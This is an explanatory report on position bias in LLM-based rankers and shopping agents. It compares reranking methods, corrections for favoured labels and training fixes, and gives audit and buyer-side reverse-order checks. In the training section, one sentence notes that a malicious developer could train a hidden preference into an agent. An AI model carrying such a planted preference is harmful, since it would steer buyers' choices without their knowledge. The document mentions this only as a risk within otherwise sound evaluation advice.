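*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* compared these approaches in 2026. Three small open models (Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) ranked 25 films or books. The one-at-a-time method in this comparison also reshuffled the remaining items after each pick. The agreement column gives the range across the three models and two datasets, and the last column gives the average share of cases in which a relevant item reached the top five.

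| Method | Model calls per list | Agreement between orders | Relevant item in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain ranking | 1 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 38% |
| Three shuffled rankings, combined | 3 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 38% |
| One item at a time | 25 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 38% |
| Calibrated correction | Up to 10, plus calibration | 0.06 to 0.12 | 41% |

Three shuffles improved agreement about two-thirds as much as selecting one item at a time, with about an eighth of the calls. The three calls can also run at the same time, while the 25 calls for selecting one item at a time must run in sequence. Neither method made the recommendations noticeably more or less accurate on average.

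The researchers also measured how much the preference between two items changed as the pair moved among the start, middle and end of the list. For Llama and films, the difference between the most and least favourable arrangements averaged 48 points with one plain ranking, 30 with three shuffles and 20 with one item at a time. These figures probably overstate the effect, because each comes from only 20 orders divided among several arrangements, but they are still useful for comparing the methods.

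The calibrated correction first measures the model's bias on up to 150 practice lists. It puts a relevant item in each position five times and records which positions the model picks from. For lists of 25 with one relevant item each, this could take 18,750 calls. The method then uses the recorded pattern to adjust its estimate of the best item over up to ten more runs. It found a relevant item most often with all three models, but its rankings hardly agreed when the order changed. Higher accuracy therefore does not prove that a repair has made an agent less sensitive to order.

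These models are far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and ranking films from a viewing history is a different task from choosing a product to buy. The number of model calls carries over to shopping agents better than the gains do, because it depends on the method and the length of the list, not on the model.

### Correcting for a favourite label

If the agent favours the label "1" rather than the first position, the simplest correction is to remove the numbers and have the agent answer with the product's name. If the data format needs an identifier, the developer can assign new random codes for each request.

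Where the model gives a probability for each label, a developer can also divide out the preference. Suppose that, over many pairs with randomly assigned letters, a model gives the letter A an average probability of 60% and B 40%. For a new pair, it gives the product labelled A 55% and the one labelled B 45%. The correction divides each probability by that letter's average:

product labelled A = 0.55 / 0.60 ≈ 0.92

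product labelled B = 0.45 / 0.40 ≈ 1.13

These invented figures become 45% and 55% when scaled to add up to 100%, so the corrected choice is the product labelled B. The method needs label probabilities, and the hotel audit could not get usable ones from any of its 12 models. It also assumes that the preference measured on one set of products holds for the next, which is doubtful for an agent whose preference depends on what the listings contain.

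### Training the model

A model's developer can try to reduce the bias during training, so that each purchase again takes only one call. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called RecRanker, which shuffles the candidates in each training example and keeps the responses that stay the same wherever the items appear. Tang and colleagues also trained models to resist biases in general, which worked much better than their warning prompt and sometimes raised accuracy above its original level. They point out that a malicious developer could use the same technique to train a hidden preference into an agent.

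### Checking a repair

To check a repair, an auditor runs the old and new versions of the agent on the same choice sets, in the same orders, and compares three results. First, the order gap should shrink. Second, the agent should change its pick less often when the order changes, even if the totals for each slot are already equal. Third, in choice sets with a clear best product, the agent should pick it at least as often as before. Without this third test, a repair that made the agent pick at random would appear to have removed the order gap.

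The choice sets should include products that the developer didn't use to design the repair. The auditor should also repeat the check after every model update.

### Rerunning the request in reverse

A buyer can do a simpler check by copying the listings into a new conversation in reverse order, with the same request and any numbering removed. Copying them is better than searching again because a new search could return different products. The buyer can't do this check if the agent never reveals the full list. It also tests only how the model chooses among the listings, not the complete shopping agent with its own instructions and search tools.

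If an agent changes its pick once when the listings are reordered, that is weak evidence of position bias. In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) explains that shuffling the answers to an exam question once mixes position bias with the effects of the content and the model's randomness. Tamba's tool therefore runs every possible order of the answers, which is 24 for a question with four options. Eight products have 40,320 possible orders, which is far too many to run, so a buyer needs a shorter test, such as four runs with the list in each direction.

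| Result of eight runs | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The same product every time | Reversing this list doesn't change the pick |
| One product in all four original runs, another in all four reversed runs | The order is very probably deciding between the two |
| Different picks even within the same order | The agent is undecided, and eight runs can't show how much of this is due to position |

The second result is unlikely to happen by luck. If order had no effect and the two products won four runs each, the chance of such a clean split would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. With three runs in each direction, it would be 10%. But the test will miss many real effects. The 80/40 agent would produce a clean split in favour of the first product only about 5% of the time, and would usually give the third result.

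If the agent picks the same product in both orders, its choice has been shown to be stable only for that list and those two orders. The agent might still pass over the product when it's in the middle of the list, and order might affect the choice when the products are more closely matched. A stable pick can also be a bad buy, because an agent fooled by a fake deal could choose that product wherever it's listed.

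If the agent's pick changes with the order of the listings, the buyer has two candidates that the agent can't reliably separate. The buyer can compare their prices, ratings and return terms directly, or tell the agent which of these matters most and run it again with both listing orders.
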